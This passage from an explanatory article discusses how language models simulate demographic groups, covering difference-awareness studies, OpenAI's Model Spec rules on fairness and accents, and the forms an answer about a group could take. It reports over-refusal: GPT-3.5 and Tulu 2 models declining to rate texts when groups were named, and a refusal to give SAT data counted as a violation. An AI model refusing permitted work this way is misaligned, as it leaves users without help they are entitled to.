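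The descriptive results apply directly to simulated groups. A developer who reduces caricature by telling a model to ignore race may also remove real differences, such as the gap between Black and White respondents' views on economic inequality that most models in *Necessary for What?* already understated. The normative results are easier to dispute. One set marks a model wrong for answering that "no additional effort is needed" to hire Black Americans in an occupation where they are underrepresented. Many Americans oppose affirmative action, and the young Black Republican woman may be one of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer other values and advise them to choose the sets relevant to their purpose.

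In a later study that included newer models, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first judge whether group membership should matter, then answer the question. Of the five methods tested, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and normative question set. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

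However, the judgements in the first step were badly unbalanced. A difference mattered in exactly half of the questions, but Llama 3 8B judged that it mattered in at least 98.9% of every set. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 96.7% of the questions on affirmative action and 10.6% of those on cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always answers that groups differ will score well on difference awareness, so part of the improvement may not reflect better judgement. On two of the four sets, replacing the model's first judgement with either the correct or the wrong one made little difference to its final answers.

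In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could serve people who disagree. It could present the range of reasonable answers, match the distribution of answers in a population, or take on a particular perspective when asked, which they call steerable pluralism. Steering may be the only way to represent someone whose views the model's default answer leaves out. But steering with a demographic label often fails to bring a model closer to the group's views. A user can instead briefly state the perspective itself, such as support for small government and school choice, without using race or sex as a proxy for it.

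### OpenAI's published rules

Model developers' instructions to their models already cover some of these choices. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives its rules different levels of authority. Users and developers can override defaults at the "user" level but not "root" rules. OpenAI notes that its models don't yet follow the document fully.

OpenAI makes fairness a root rule for its assistant, which shouldn't show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. For example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The assistant also shouldn't avoid discussing differences between groups. If a user asks for SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education, the approved answer gives the figures with their source and mentions underlying factors such as access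 to good schools, while a refusal counts as a violation.

The rules on accents come close to defining caricature. The assistant should be willing to explain cloud computing in a Mexican accent, but it breaks the rule if it compares the cloud to a tortilla factory, because the user asked only for the accent. It also shouldn't mention "brave sherpas" when describing Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent. These are user-level defaults, so a user could presumably ask for an exaggerated accent, as long as the result didn't break the root rule against demeaning protected groups.

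To illustrate inferring identity, OpenAI describes a user on video who wears traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI treats suggesting dishes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate as a violation, calling it "presumptuous and potentially offensive". The approved reply is to ask which cuisines or ingredients the user prefers.

The assistant has more freedom in role-play, where it should take part without imposing an objective point of view. It should generally be willing to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and a developer may instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. But by default it should present different views on affirmative action without taking a side, so it would have no correct option on the affirmative-action questions in the difference-awareness benchmark.

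OpenAI has since added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Here the company wants group membership to change how a model treats someone. The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for August 2026 concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, with no mention of fairness or stereotypes.

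These rules would stop a model from adding heritage and hardship to the Black Republican woman's opinion on school lunches, but not from making her a supporter every time. This is because each reply could be free of stereotypes even if the thousand replies together were a caricature.

### Choosing a form of answer

A system that has only the woman's labels and the 75% estimate could respond in several ways.

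| Option | Response about free school lunches | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | A first-person reply for or against | A fictional character |
| Distribution | About 75% support, probably between 60% and 87%, based on ten interviews and results for larger groups | Describing a group or estimating a person's view |
| Several members | Three supporters and one opponent, with different reasons | Exploring the arguments within a group |
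| Ask | A question to the woman herself | Talking to a user |
| Decline | An explanation that the evidence is too thin | A decision about a real person with too little evidence |

A reply written as one person is the easiest kind to read and to mistake for the view of the whole group. Even if a quarter of the group is opposed and the system picks views at random in that proportion, so that about 250 of every 1,000 users see an opponent, each user still sees only one person. This does little harm in a novel but a lot in market research, where someone may quote the reply as a finding.

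A distribution of members' views is the most informative answer to a question about a group, provided that real data support it. Percentages that a model generates itself have no sample size, so the source matters as much as the number. A distribution also leaves out the reasons for people's views, and readers may remember a majority figure, such as 75%, and forget the range of views.

Showing several members of the group restores the reasons and the disagreement. The system should fix the proportions in advance, because four people drawn at random from this group would include no opponent 32% of the time. But four invented women can easily become stock characters, and making one of the four an opponent still depends on the estimate being right. Their reasons also need a source, such as the ten interviews.

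Asking the woman is the most accurate option when she is present, and it satisfies Eidelson's concern for her own choices. But it takes her time, and the system shouldn't ask for her race or party if her question doesn't depend on them. A researcher who can't reach her can't ask her, which is a reason to spend the money on more interviews.

Declining to answer avoids a false portrait but leaves the user to guess, perhaps with a worse stereotype than the model's. A system may also decline more often for small or stigmatised groups, which would leave them underrepresented in its results. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* reports that GPT-3.5 and the Tulu 2 models refused relatively often to rate offensive texts, especially when the prompt named groups such as Black people. When a system does decline, it should report what evidence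 exists, even if that is only ten interviews, so that the user can judge whether to find more people to ask.
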